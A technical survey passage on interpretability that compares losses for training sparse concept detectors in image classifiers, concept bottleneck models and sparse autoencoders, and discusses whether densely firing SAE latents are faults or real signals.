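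Training minimises two losses, focal sparsity and uncertainty region alignment. The second links the detectors to the network's predictions. It moves each patch's activation vector towards a point where every detector is exactly at its threshold, runs the result through the rest of the network and penalises confident predictions. This assumes that if it is unclear which concepts are present, the predicted class should be unclear too.

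*Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) had already added a loss based on the network's classifications. That version removed only the concepts that were present, so it treated confident evidence that a concept was absent the same as no evidence.

### What the ceiling changed

Two scores summarise how well a set of detectors matches Broden's labels. The papers define them as integrals over an IoU cut-off, but both reduce to sums. The total score adds up the IoU of every detector with the concept it is named after. The variety score adds up the IoU of only the best detector for each concept. Because both scores add up IoUs, they differ from the number of concepts detected. For example, one set of 448 detectors had a variety score of 32 but covered 222 concepts at Network Dissection's usual cut-off.

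When the 2023 study removed the floor to test its effect, the total score fell from well above that of the network's own neurons to well below it in both ResNet18 and VGG16. Variety was also higher with the floor, although for VGG16 it only reached the level of the neurons.

In 2025, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested the ceiling without uncertainty region alignment, using 448 detectors on ResNet18 and 1,120 on EfficientNet. Each row after the second adds one loss to the row above it.

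| Network and losses | Precision | Recall | Detectors active per patch | Total | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, perpendicular directions | 0.71 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| ResNet18, free directions, plain entropy | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 40.9 | 19.1 |
| ResNet18, with focal sparsity | 0.85 | 0.19 | 1.13 | 39.3 | 25.4 |
| ResNet18, with focal sparsity and ceiling | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 47.1 | 29.0 |
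| EfficientNet, perpendicular directions | 0.67 | 0.17 | 3.36 | 46.9 | 14.4 |
| EfficientNet, free directions, plain entropy | 0.78 | 0.23 | 1.29 | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| EfficientNet, with focal sparsity | 0.78 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| EfficientNet, with focal sparsity and ceiling | 0.74 | 0.22 | 1.57 | 28.7 | 16.0 |

Adding the ceiling raised variety by about 14% in both networks, while precision fell by 0.02 in one and 0.04 in the other. The standard deviation between detectors was about 0.2 in every row, but the study doesn't show how much the averages vary between training runs. The drops in precision and part of the gain in variety could therefore be noise.

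The loss against over-activation did not improve precision. A detector that activates on a very large group of patches may still be correct, especially if it is labeled with a common concept. The ceiling makes such a detector stop activating on some patches, and other detectors can then activate on them. As a result, the number of active detectors per patch did not fall much in either network, and it rose in ResNet18. Recall rose slightly in both networks, so the ceiling is not the main reason recall is low.

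The study reports no firing rates for individual detectors, so it is unclear how many exceeded the ceiling before the loss was added. If only a few did, the entire gain in variety would have to come from a handful of freed patches.

Uncertainty region alignment increased variety further, from 29.0 to 32.1 in ResNet18 and from 16.0 to 16.5 in EfficientNet, with little change in precision. The next table compares all three versions of the method, with 512 detectors for ResNet18 and 2,048 for ResNet50.

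| Version | ResNet18 total | ResNet18 variety | ResNet50 total | ResNet50 variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 60.9 | 28.4 | 124.7 | 18.5 |
| 2024 | 69.4 | 31.5 | 131.7 | 26.9 |
| 2025 | 52.5 | 37.8 | 209.2 | 33.0 |

The 2025 version found the greatest variety in both networks but the lowest total in ResNet18. It changed the constraints, losses and optimisation together, so this comparison gives little evidence about the effect of the ceiling alone.

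The complete 2025 method also produced more precise detectors than the networks' own neurons in a comparison that used as many detectors as the layer had neurons.

| Network | Precision, neurons | Precision, learned | Average precision, neurons | Average precision, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
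| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

Some of the learned detectors' advantage in precision comes from the thresholds. Doumanoglou and colleagues set the neurons' thresholds with Network Dissection's top-0.5% rule, which left about ten neurons active per patch in Inception-v3, compared with two or three learned detectors. The learned detectors also had higher average precision, which needs no threshold, in every network, though only slightly in VGG16.

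All of these experiments used convolutional networks and at most as many detectors as the layer has dimensions. The study did not compare the detectors with SAEs, which usually have many more latents than dimensions. The ceiling would also need to be changed for use in an SAE, because a ReLU latent has no maximum output, so the mean of y^γ would depend on how strongly the latent fires as well as how often.

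### Comparison with supervised detectors

Doumanoglou and colleagues compared their 512 unsupervised detectors for ResNet18 with linear classifiers trained on Broden's labels. The supervised training used up to 20 negative examples for each positive one, including hard negatives, and covered only the concepts that the unsupervised detectors had been named after. This favours the unsupervised method because the comparison leaves out the concepts it missed.

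| Detectors | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Unsupervised | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Unsupervised, same-named detectors combined | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Unsupervised, thresholds relearned with labels | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

The two methods have almost the same precision, but the unsupervised detectors find only a third as much of each concept, so on this measure they fire too rarely. Combining all detectors with the same name raised recall to 0.35, which shows that different detectors often cover different examples of one concept.

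For the last row, the researchers kept each detector's direction and used labels to choose the threshold with the best F1 score. Recall more than doubled, but precision fell to 0.60. The supervised detectors were better on both. The high precision of the original detectors therefore depends on strict thresholds, and their directions separate the concepts less well than the supervised ones do. Their average precision is also lower, at 0.47 against 0.77.

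Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that the strict sparsity objective causes the low recall. On average, 3.08 supervised detectors were active on a patch, compared with 1.28 unsupervised ones. This fits the red car example, where "car" and "red" both apply but the entropy loss favours a single detector. The named detectors covered 165 kinds of scene and 66 kinds of object but only one colour. But none of the network's own neurons qualified as a colour detector either, so its last convolutional layer may contain little information about colour.

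In the 2023 study, the unsupervised method seemed to do better. Its detectors had a higher total score than the supervised ones for objects and parts, but lower variety. The total favours a method that learns several detectors for the same concept, because it counts each of them. The supervised method learned only one detector per concept.

### Using a detector to correct a network

False firings matter more when a detector controls a change to the network. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a small network to recognise three chess pieces and added the word "rook" as a watermark to half of the rook images. The network learned to rely on the watermark. When they added it to every test image, the network classified every piece as a rook, and accuracy dropped from 93% to 34%.

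They then learned six detectors without labels, and one of them matched the watermark with an IoU of 0.85. In each patch, they subtracted the watermark's writing direction in proportion to this detector's output:

x′ = ReLU(x − y k s)

where s is the writing direction and k reduces the watermark signal to its average level in patches without a watermark. Accuracy on watermarked images rose to 65%, while accuracy on clean images fell by only one percentage point. If the detector had fired on many clean patches, the correction would have altered those as well. The test set had only about 63 clean images, so one percentage point is less than one image, and a larger test might reveal more damage.

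The improvement also depended on using the direction s. Using a random direction instead did not improve accuracy in nine of ten trials, nor did using the detector's own reading direction.

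## Losses that tie a detector to one class or separate it from the others

A loss that only limits how often a detector fires doesn't distinguish correct firings from false ones. Other losses use more information, such as the class of each input, which other detectors are active, which part of an image a detector responds to, or how its direction relates to those of other detectors. These losses have different purposes, so they differ in what they penalize.

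### Rewarding and penalising class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether image classifiers need class-selective units at all. Switching off units in a finished network cannot settle this, because the network has already learned to rely on them. They instead added the class selectivity index, which compares a unit's mean activation for its favourite class with its mean for all the others, to the training loss:

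loss = cross-entropy − αS

Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. S is the index averaged over the units in each layer and then over layers, so that wide layers don't count for more than narrow ones. A positive α rewards class selectivity and a negative α penalises it. The output layer is excluded because a classifier's outputs have to be class-selective.

For the convolutional network ResNet18, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, penalising selectivity had these effects:

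| α | Average index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No clear difference from α = 0 |

Stronger penalties than these reduced accuracy. In ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the penalty could reduce the average index by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, but reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In VGG16, a tenfold reduction in the index lowered accuracy by about 1%.

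Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks, even at the smallest weight tested. At α = 5, ResNet18's accuracy was about 25%. The reward also produced many dead units in ResNet20, but using an activation function that prevented dead units did not restore accuracy.

The penalty might only move class selectivity from single units to combinations of units. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation with the highest average selectivity index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. In the earlier layers, then, the penalty removed some selectivity rather than just moving it.

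### A higher index without fewer firings

The reward did little to reduce how often units fired. In ResNet20 at α = 0.7, when accuracy had dropped by 5%, most units still responded to more than 80% of images. In ResNet18, α had to reach 10 before more than 10% of units were silent on at least half of the images.

The formula suggests one reason, which is that each false firing adds very little to the loss. If a unit has mean activation a for its favourite class and b for the rest, a small increase in a raises the index by 2b/(a + b)² per unit of change, and a small decrease in b raises it by 2a/(a + b)². For a unit with an index of 0.35, a is about twice b, so lowering b raises the index about twice as much as raising a by the same amount. But with 200 equally common classes, b is an average over 199 times as many images as a. Raising the activation on one image of the favourite class therefore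 improves the index about 96 times as much as lowering it by the same amount on one image of another class.

A unit can also get a high index at large positive weights by being inactive on nearly all images, including most of those in its own class. Leavitt and Morcos think this probably happened in ResNet20, where more units became inactive on at least half of the images.

### Robustness and the first epoch

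Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, tested the same kinds of ResNet on images with corruptions such as noise and blur. Penalising class selectivity raised accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images by up to 4%, but it also made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which use the network's own gradients to find small changes to an image that cause errors. Rewarding selectivity had the opposite effects.

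A small change in the input caused a larger change in the output of networks with low selectivity than in that of selective networks. Ordinary corruptions and adversarial attacks also changed their activations along more dimensions, and in early layers this increase was much larger for attacks. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that attacks exploit dimensions that matter for classification, whereas ordinary corruptions affect those dimensions less consistently.

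The effect of the penalty also depends on when it starts. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (passes through the training data). Class selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the final layers.

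They applied a strong penalty on selectivity (α = −20) to the early and middle layers only. This reduced accuracy throughout training if the penalty was present from the start, but hardly at all if it began after one to five epochs. With α = −1, the starting time made little difference, which fits the earlier finding that networks tolerate mild penalties. Rewarding selectivity during the first four epochs did not improve accuracy.

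Class-selective units in these layers may be left over from a crude solution the network learned early in training. The layers represent images in similar ways at the start of training, so later layers could reuse class information from earlier ones. This explanation is speculative, and the evidence from switching units off is mixed. Switching off the most selective units did more damage early in training than later, but switching off random units did even more damage at every stage, except in the last layers.

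### Why a class is not a concept

A detector can be perfectly selective for a concept without being selective for a class. Suppose a concept is present at equal strength in every image of some classes and absent from all the others. With 200 classes, a perfect detector for it has the following class selectivity index:

| Classes with the concept | Index of a perfect detector |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
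| 20 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.34 |

The last value is about the average for ResNet18 without the extra loss. Rewarding a high index would push a detector for stripes or wheels to specialise in one striped animal or one vehicle, while penalising it might leave such detectors intact or even encourage them. Neither the original experiments nor the study of early training compared units with concept labels, so the accuracy gain from lower class selectivity is not evidence that concept selectivity fell or that it is harmful.

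Freiesleben takes the regularisation results to show that selectivity is unnecessary for good performance, and notes that dropout and self-supervised training also reduce selectivity without hurting performance. This is a good reason not to assume that a network relies on its most selective units. But a selective detector can still help people monitor a network, even if the network would classify equally well without it.

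### Too many concepts in one explanation

Concept bottleneck models first estimate which concepts are present, in a layer that people can inspect, and then predict the answer from those estimates alone. A detector that fires when its concept is absent can therefore directly change the prediction.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) adds such a path to language models. Small modules convert activations at several layers into concept scores for each token, then combine these into scores for the whole text. The model learns the concepts without concept labels, and other language models name them afterwards. On GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts labelled with 28 emotion categories, the model has 672 concepts, 56 at each of 12 layers.

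One of its training losses, the exclusivity loss, acts on how a text's activity is divided among concepts. If c_ij is the score of concept j on text i, then

p_ij = |c_ij| / Σ_m |c_im|

L_excl = −(1/B) Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log p_ij

where B is the number of texts in the batch. This is the entropy that Doumanoglou and colleagues use to make detectors fire sparsely on image patches, here applied to concepts in a text. Four concepts at strength 1 and one concept at strength 4 have the same L1 penalty, but their entropies are 1.39 and 0.

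The study removed one loss at a time on GoEmotions and trained each version five times. Macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over emotions.

| Training losses | Activity in the ten strongest concepts | Average correlation between concepts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 6.8% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| All selected losses | 13.0% | 0.208 | 0.453 |
| Without exclusivity | 12.0% | 0.214 | 0.462 |
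| Without L1 | 7.6% | 0.228 | 0.455 |

The exclusivity loss concentrated activity only slightly, and the L1 penalty concentrated it much more. This result also depends on the weights chosen for the two losses, so it does not show that L1 is better in general. The differences in F1 are smaller than the typical variation between runs.

The bottleneck itself lowers macro-F1 more than these losses do. In the main comparison, an ordinary RoBERTa model without the concept path had a macro-F1 of 0.523, compared with 0.459 for the concept model and 0.451 for a version with the same path trained only to classify.

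Concentrated activity is not the same as selectivity. On AG News, a dataset of news articles in four categories, Ranjbar and colleagues also measured how closely concepts matched single categories, which they call purity.

| Model | Activity in the ten strongest concepts | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Concept path, classification loss only | 10% | 0.47 |
| Concept path, all selected losses | 50% | 0.51 |
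| HI-Concept | 99.8% | 0.43 |
| CB-LLM | 32% | 0.82 |

The full set of losses made activity five times more concentrated but raised purity only slightly. HI-Concept, an earlier method, had the most concentrated activity and the lowest purity. CB-LLM had the highest purity, which is unsurprising because its concepts come from descriptions of the categories.

Exclusivity acts on each text separately, so it has the same loophole as the entropy loss for image patches. The entropy is zero even if the same concept is the only one active on every text. An optional loss discourages the model from relying on the same few concepts for many texts. The final GoEmotions model omits this loss because different emotions often share evidence, and adding it lowered macro-F1 to 0.442.

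### The right concept in the wrong place

A bird-recognition model might correctly report a "black beak" but base this on the wing, because the two often occur together. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, try to prevent this without human labels for the concepts or their locations.

Their model divides an image into patches and averages the patches' activation vectors to compute each concept's score. A patch's influence V on a concept is its contribution to that score. For each concept, the model also learns a prototype, a vector that should resemble patches showing the concept. CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text, limits which prototypes each patch can help train. Comparing the prototype with every patch gives a map M of where the concept should be. The locality loss is

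L_local = Σ_k KL(softmax(V_k) ‖ softmax(M_k))

where softmax turns each map into shares that sum to 1, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose an image has two patches and the map gives the beak patch 90% and the wing patch 10%. The loss is 0 if the influence has the same split, 0.51 if it is even and 1.76 if it is reversed.

Adding the same amount to V on every patch leaves the loss unchanged. The loss can therefore correct which patches a concept's score comes from, but it does not directly stop the model from falsely detecting an absent concept.

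Jeon and colleagues compared their model with LfCBM and VLG-CBM, which also learn without human concept labels. They measured how often the most influential region contained the annotated part, or the lesion in skin images. They also measured precision by asking GPT-4o whether the concepts that contributed most to each prediction were in the image.

| Dataset | Correct region: LfCBM | VLG-CBM | New model | Precision: LfCBM | VLG-CBM | New model |
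|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 65% | 54% | 72% | 45% | 68% | 77% |
| Animals | 57% | 55% | 82% | 58% | 76% | 76% |
| Cars | 38% | 21% | 72% | 59% | 69% | 65% |
| Skin diseases | 87% | 65% | 85% | 47% | 50% | 53% |

Localisation improved most for cars, where precision was lower than VLG-CBM's. Classification accuracy was similar to the other models', though one to two percentage points below VLG-CBM's on birds, cars and skin diseases. GPT-4o was instructed to be lenient. Precision on birds was lower with human annotations, at 63%, but still above VLG-CBM's 55%.

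The region test favours the new model because it uses Grad-CAM, which computes essentially the same influence map that the locality loss trains. Blacking out the part in the image is a more independent test. On birds, this reduced the new model's concept scores by 21%, compared with 13% for LfCBM and 10% for VLG-CBM. The new model depends more on the right region than the other two, but most of its score remains when that region is gone.

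None of the reported ablations removes the locality loss alone. The new model also trains the whole vision network, whereas the other two train only linear layers on top of it, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the loss.

### Penalising latents that others can build

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce detectors for blends of concepts. Bussmann and others trained a smaller "meta-SAE" to reconstruct an SAE's decoder directions. It rebuilt the direction of an "Einstein" latent from more general directions for "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

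Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trains the two SAEs together and penalises directions that are easy to rebuild. If d_i is the decoder direction of latent i and d̂_i is the meta-SAE's reconstruction, the decomposability penalty is

p_i = exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²)

L = L_SAE + λ₂ × (average of p_i over all latents)

With σ² = 1, the penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0.61 for a squared error of 0.5 and 0.37 for a squared error of 1. The gradient that pushes a direction away from its reconstruction is largest when the squared error is σ²/2. It is zero when the reconstruction is perfect, even though the penalty is highest there. Training alternates between ten updates of the main SAE, which move its directions away from their reconstructions, and five updates of the meta-SAE, which learns to reconstruct the new directions.

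The main test used GPT-2 large, with 20,480 latents in the main SAE and 1,800 in the meta-SAE. Levinson measured co-firing by φ, the correlation between two latents when each is recorded only as on or off. At the best setting, the average absolute φ over all pairs was 7.5% lower than in an SAE trained without the penalty. The average fuzzing score, which here runs from −1 to 1, rose from 0.230 to 0.248, and reconstruction error increased by 9.3%.

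Both SAEs used BatchTopK with an L0 of 64, so their latents had the same average firing rate, about 0.3%. The rates of individual latents were also distributed similarly. The improvement therefore did not come from making latents fire less often, and the penalty does not directly fix a latent that fires too much.

The fall in co-firing may be smaller than it seems. The new SAE had an average absolute φ of about 0.00210, compared with 0.00227 for the comparison SAE. But Levinson also reports an average of about 0.00215 for four independent SAEs trained without the penalty. If these measurements are comparable, the new SAE's value was only about 2% below that average. Stronger penalties increased co-firing in all three settings with λ₂ = 1.

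The gain in interpretability is also uneven. When Levinson matched each latent with its closest counterpart in the other SAE, the latent from the SAE trained with the penalty scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs. In each of four examples, a single latent in the original SAE covered several meanings of a word, while the SAE trained with the penalty had a separate latent for each meaning. The last two examples come from a less thoroughly trained SAE on Gemma 2 9B.

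| Word | Original score | Scores of the new latents |
|---|---|---|
| too | 0.73 | 0.68 (excess), 0.17 ("also") |
| let | 0.64 | 0.65 (suggestion), 0.27 (transition), 0.50 (permission) |
| cookies | 0.49 | 0.55 (food), 0.35 and 0.54 (web tracking) |
| flash | 0.60 | 0.36 (sudden event), 0.73 (Adobe software) |

These splits make sense, but in every case the new latents' average score is lower than the original's. Scores for single latents are unreliable, so the lower averages do not show that the splits are bad. Testing the new latents on labelled examples of each meaning would show whether they are more precise.

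### What each loss counts as an error

| Loss | Error | What the loss can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for class selectivity | Activity outside the unit's favourite class | Low precision when the class is rare |
| Exclusivity | Several concepts active in one text | One concept active on every text |
| Locality | Influence from the wrong part of an image | A concept reported when it is absent |
| Decomposability | A direction that the meta-SAE can rebuild | A distinct direction with too low a threshold |

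Suppose a detector for striped wings also fires on striped tails. The reward for class selectivity discourages this only if the tails belong to other classes. Exclusivity discourages it only if another concept is active too, and training might then suppress the other concept instead. The locality loss can correct the detector if the prototype for striped wings distinguishes wings from tails. The decomposability penalty depends on whether the meta-SAE can build "striped wing" from directions such as "striped" and "wing", so it is the same whether or not the detector fires on tails.

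## Whether frequently firing latents are faults or real signals

A penalty on high firing rates makes sense if the latents it suppresses are mistakes, but researchers disagree about whether they are. On one view, dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens) are by-products of training that help an SAE reconstruct activations but match nothing the language model uses. On the other, some information matters for every token, such as the token's position in its sentence, so a latent that tracks it accurately has to fire often.

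The view that frequently firing latents are faults used to be common. Chen and Batson at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that they had often assumed dense features to be uninterpretable noise. They inspected the ten densest features in a transcoder with 30 million features. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts what a layer computes instead of rebuilding the layer's activations. They found plausible interpretations for six of the ten, including ones for newlines, commas and words that carry content. They would have expected broad features to split into rarer ones in such a large dictionary. Because these ten had not split, they suspected that all of them had some interpretable role.

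### An early pruning experiment

Marks and Mueller (2023), in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, released SAEs for Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model. In the later layers, the SAEs with 8,192 latents had a large cluster of latents that fired frequently. They suspected that these latents were uninterpretable but improved reconstruction enough to make the SAEs look better than they were. They also speculated, with very low confidence, that the cluster came from restarting dead latents late in training, since restarted latents tend to fire very often at first.

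A test in the discussion below the post deleted every latent with a firing rate above 0.038 from the layer 3 SAE, without retraining. "Loss recovered" measures how much of the language model's predictive ability remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 175 | 90.2% |
| After deleting 2,041 latents | just under 40 | 77.9% |
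| Separately trained sparser SAE | 40 | 76.5% |

The prediction before the test was about 72%. The pruned SAE had a higher reconstruction error than the sparser one but damaged the model's predictions slightly less. This suggested that frequent latents mostly reconstruct things the model does not use.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Marks and Mueller later corrected the error figures in their post, so the comparison of errors is uncertain. The sparser SAE was also a poor baseline, because an overly strong L1 penalty had left only 23% of its latents alive. The deletion lowered performance by 12 percentage points relative to the original SAE, so the deleted latents mattered to the model's predictions. Their average firing rate was about 6.6%, so many of them were not dense by the usual convention.

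### Retraining without the dense subspace

Sun and colleagues tested the by-product view more directly. If the training procedure alone creates dense latents, they should appear whatever the activations contain. The test had five steps:

1. Train a TopK SAE on activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B.
2. Find the subspace that its dense latents span, meaning all combinations of their directions.
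3. Set the part of every activation vector that lies in this subspace to zero.
4. Train a new SAE on what remains.
5. For comparison, do the same with an equal number of latents that are not dense.

The new SAEs learned virtually no dense latents, whether the dictionary had 16,384 or 32,768 latents. SAEs trained without the comparison subspace learned many more dense latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training did not remove them.

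Dense latents therefore depend on something in the model's activations, but the test doesn't show that each one corresponds to a single dense signal. Sun and colleagues suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and removing the subspace would remove such mixtures too. The comparison also matched the number of latents but not the amount of variance removed. The dense subspace probably carries much more variance, and removing that variance could by itself cause a new SAE to learn fewer dense latents.

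The earlier workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different individual dense latents. Dense latents are active together so often that many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same subspace. A label that fits a dense latent in one training run may therefore not fit any latent in another.

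### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then examined the dense latents in Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They used automated tests to sort these latents into six kinds.

| Kind | What it seems to track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
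| Context-binding | The current topic, which differs from text to text | Over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the intended direction |
| Nullspace | Parts of the activations with little direct effect on the next token | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
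| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | AUROC above 0.75 |
| Principal-component | The direction in which activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Position latents are the clearest support for the view that frequently firing latents are real signals. A model has to track how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop. Adding extra line breaks to a text did not change the paragraph latents, so they seem to follow paragraphs and not just newline characters. Every token has some position, so the information is in how strongly a latent fires, and it makes little sense to ask whether a particular firing is correct.

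Alphabet latents, which relate to the first letter of the next token, show that a signal can be real and still make a poor detector. They are dense only in the last layer, where they make up a fifth of all dense latents. The latent for U fires on 11% of tokens. Far fewer than 11% of English words begin with U, so most of its firings must come before tokens that don't. The latent might still be useful to the model, for example by making tokens that begin with U slightly more or less likely.

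For many dense latents in the early layers, whether a token was a meaningful word predicted whether the latent fired, with an AUROC of about 0.8. When both variables are yes-or-no, the AUROC is the average of the share of firings that fall on meaningful words and the share of tokens where the latent is silent that are other words. If both shares are 80%, a fifth of the latent's firings fall on other words.

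### The steering and entropy tests

Context-binding latents, found mostly in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text. One fired on facts about a casino in one article and on healthcare in another. A second latent, pointing in the opposite direction, fired on the search for a buyer in the first article and on a press conference in the second.

Sun and colleagues tested whether such latents affect what the model writes. They gave it a passage of at least 400 tokens and generated three continuations, one unsteered and one steered towards each latent of the pair. To steer, they removed the pair's directions from the activations and added one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in the passage. Another language model then judged which latent's earlier examples each continuation resembled.

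For one pair, 81.5% of the changes in verdict went in the intended direction, compared with about half if steering had altered the text at random. Across the 11 best pairs, the judge rated 2% to 5% of cases unclear when its examples came from the same passage, but 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

This fits the idea that the model reuses these directions to mark whichever topic is current. The evidence is not conclusive, because the 11 pairs were those where steering worked best, and the latents might instead represent something general that is too abstract to describe. If the idea is right, such a latent would have low precision under any fixed label, and a low auto-interpretability score would not be evidence of a fault.

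The entropy test concerns nullspace latents. A language model converts its final activation vector into a score for each token, and these latents point substantially along directions that barely affect the scores. At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents point substantially along the ten directions with the weakest effect, but three-quarters of those latents are dense, and they make up 40% of the SAE's dense latents.

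These directions can still influence the prediction indirectly. Before computing the scores, the model divides the vector by its overall size, a step called RMSNorm. A large component in a weak direction therefore shrinks all the scores and makes the model less certain. For example, if two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 0, halving the scores lowers the first token's probability from 88% to 73%.

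Sun and colleagues replaced the activations' component along each nullspace latent's direction with a constant and measured the entropy (uncertainty) of the model's predictions. Some latents had much larger effects than 50 randomly chosen ones. Removing the direction of the most influential pair lowered entropy, and this effect shrank substantially when they held the RMSNorm scale fixed, as expected under this mechanism. This is the study's strongest evidence that the model uses a dense signal. But other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

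More than half of the dense latents have no explanation. Those along the principal component are defined only by geometry and generally have no clear meaning. A second workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had linked dense latents in general to the main directions of variance. The full study found that only one pair of latents reconstructs most of the first principal component, and that the other dense latents lie mostly outside the top five components.

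### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most dense latents have a partner that points the opposite way. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. If e_i and d_i are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i,

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

The score is close to 1 when both directions of some other latent are nearly opposite to those of latent i. Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but the study found none. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, the two latents in a pair never fire on the same token.

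*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains the pairs as a consequence of the standard SAE loss. Dorrell considers a single variable that lies along one line and works out which latents reconstruct it with the lowest loss, given an L1 penalty and no negative activations. When the penalty is weak, reconstruction is almost exact, so the best solution is the one with the lowest total activation.

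Suppose the variable takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The decoder bias supplies a starting value, and the latents supply the difference. A single latent can only add to the starting value, so the bias has to be 0. With two opposite latents, one can add and the other can subtract, so the bias can be 2.

| How often each value occurs | Latents | Average total activation | Firing rates |
|---|---|---|---|
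| All equally often | One, bias 0 | 2.0 | 80% |
| All equally often | Two, bias 2 | 1.2 | 40% and 40% |
| 0 in 80% of inputs, the others in 5% each | One, bias 0 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0 in 80% of inputs, the others in 5% each | Two, bias 2 | 1.8 | 85% and 10% |

Total activation is the average distance from the bias, and setting the bias to the median minimises it. If the variable is at its minimum in more than half of inputs, the median is the minimum and one latent is enough. Otherwise the median lies higher, and the SAE needs a latent on each side of it. Dorrell also proved that two latents are always enough, even when the variable has a separate clump of very high values.

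In this theory, neither latent of a pair can fire on more than half of inputs, because at most half of the values lie on each side of the median. This limit is consistent with the range of 10% to 50% that Sun and colleagues describe, but many of the SAEs in Zhang and Wang's benchmark had a latent that fired on 99% of inputs. Real SAEs reconstruct many variables at once, and their encoders are less flexible than the theory assumes.

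The proof also uses an L1 penalty, but the pairs appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A similar argument works for an L0 penalty. With the bias at a common middle value, the SAE can leave nearby values unreconstructed with little added error, and it needs a latent on each side to reconstruct the rest.

Not all dense features come in opposite pairs, however. In the transcoder that Chen and Batson studied, the two dense features with the most clearly complementary meanings were "unlikely to end a sentence" and "possible end of a sentence or clause", and their cosine similarity was only −0.14. A transcoder's features describe steps in a computation, and there is no reason for those steps to come in opposites.

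### Allowing negative activations

If a latent's activation can be negative, one latent with the bias at the median represents values on both sides of it with the same L1 penalty as a pair, so the second latent is redundant. *AbsTopK* (2025) introduced such an SAE, which keeps the activations with the largest absolute values. Dorrell reports that the pairs disappear in these SAEs and credits the finding to Sun and colleagues, but their paper describes the pairs only in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

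*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides support from artificial data containing pairs of features that point in opposite directions and never occur together. An SAE with signed activations needed one latent per pair, while a non-negative SAE needed two.

It is less clear that signed SAEs are better overall. In *AbsTopK*, they outperformed TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that signed SAEs cut reconstruction error by 30–40% on artificial data but had higher error than TopK on real activations from a language model and a vision model. Signed latents also fire more often. Merging two latents that each fire on 40% of tokens gives one that fires on 80%, so a penalty on firing rates would favour keeping them separate.

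An opposite pair can also represent two separate features. In the toy model studied in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), superposition placed two features in opposite directions along the same line (a cosine similarity of −0.9998). An SAE learned one latent for that line, which fired for one feature and never for the other. A signed latent would detect both but treat two unrelated concepts as one. The distribution of activations along the line might distinguish this case from a single dense variable, which would take many intermediate values. Two rare features would leave most inputs near zero, with a separate group on each side.

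### Massive activations

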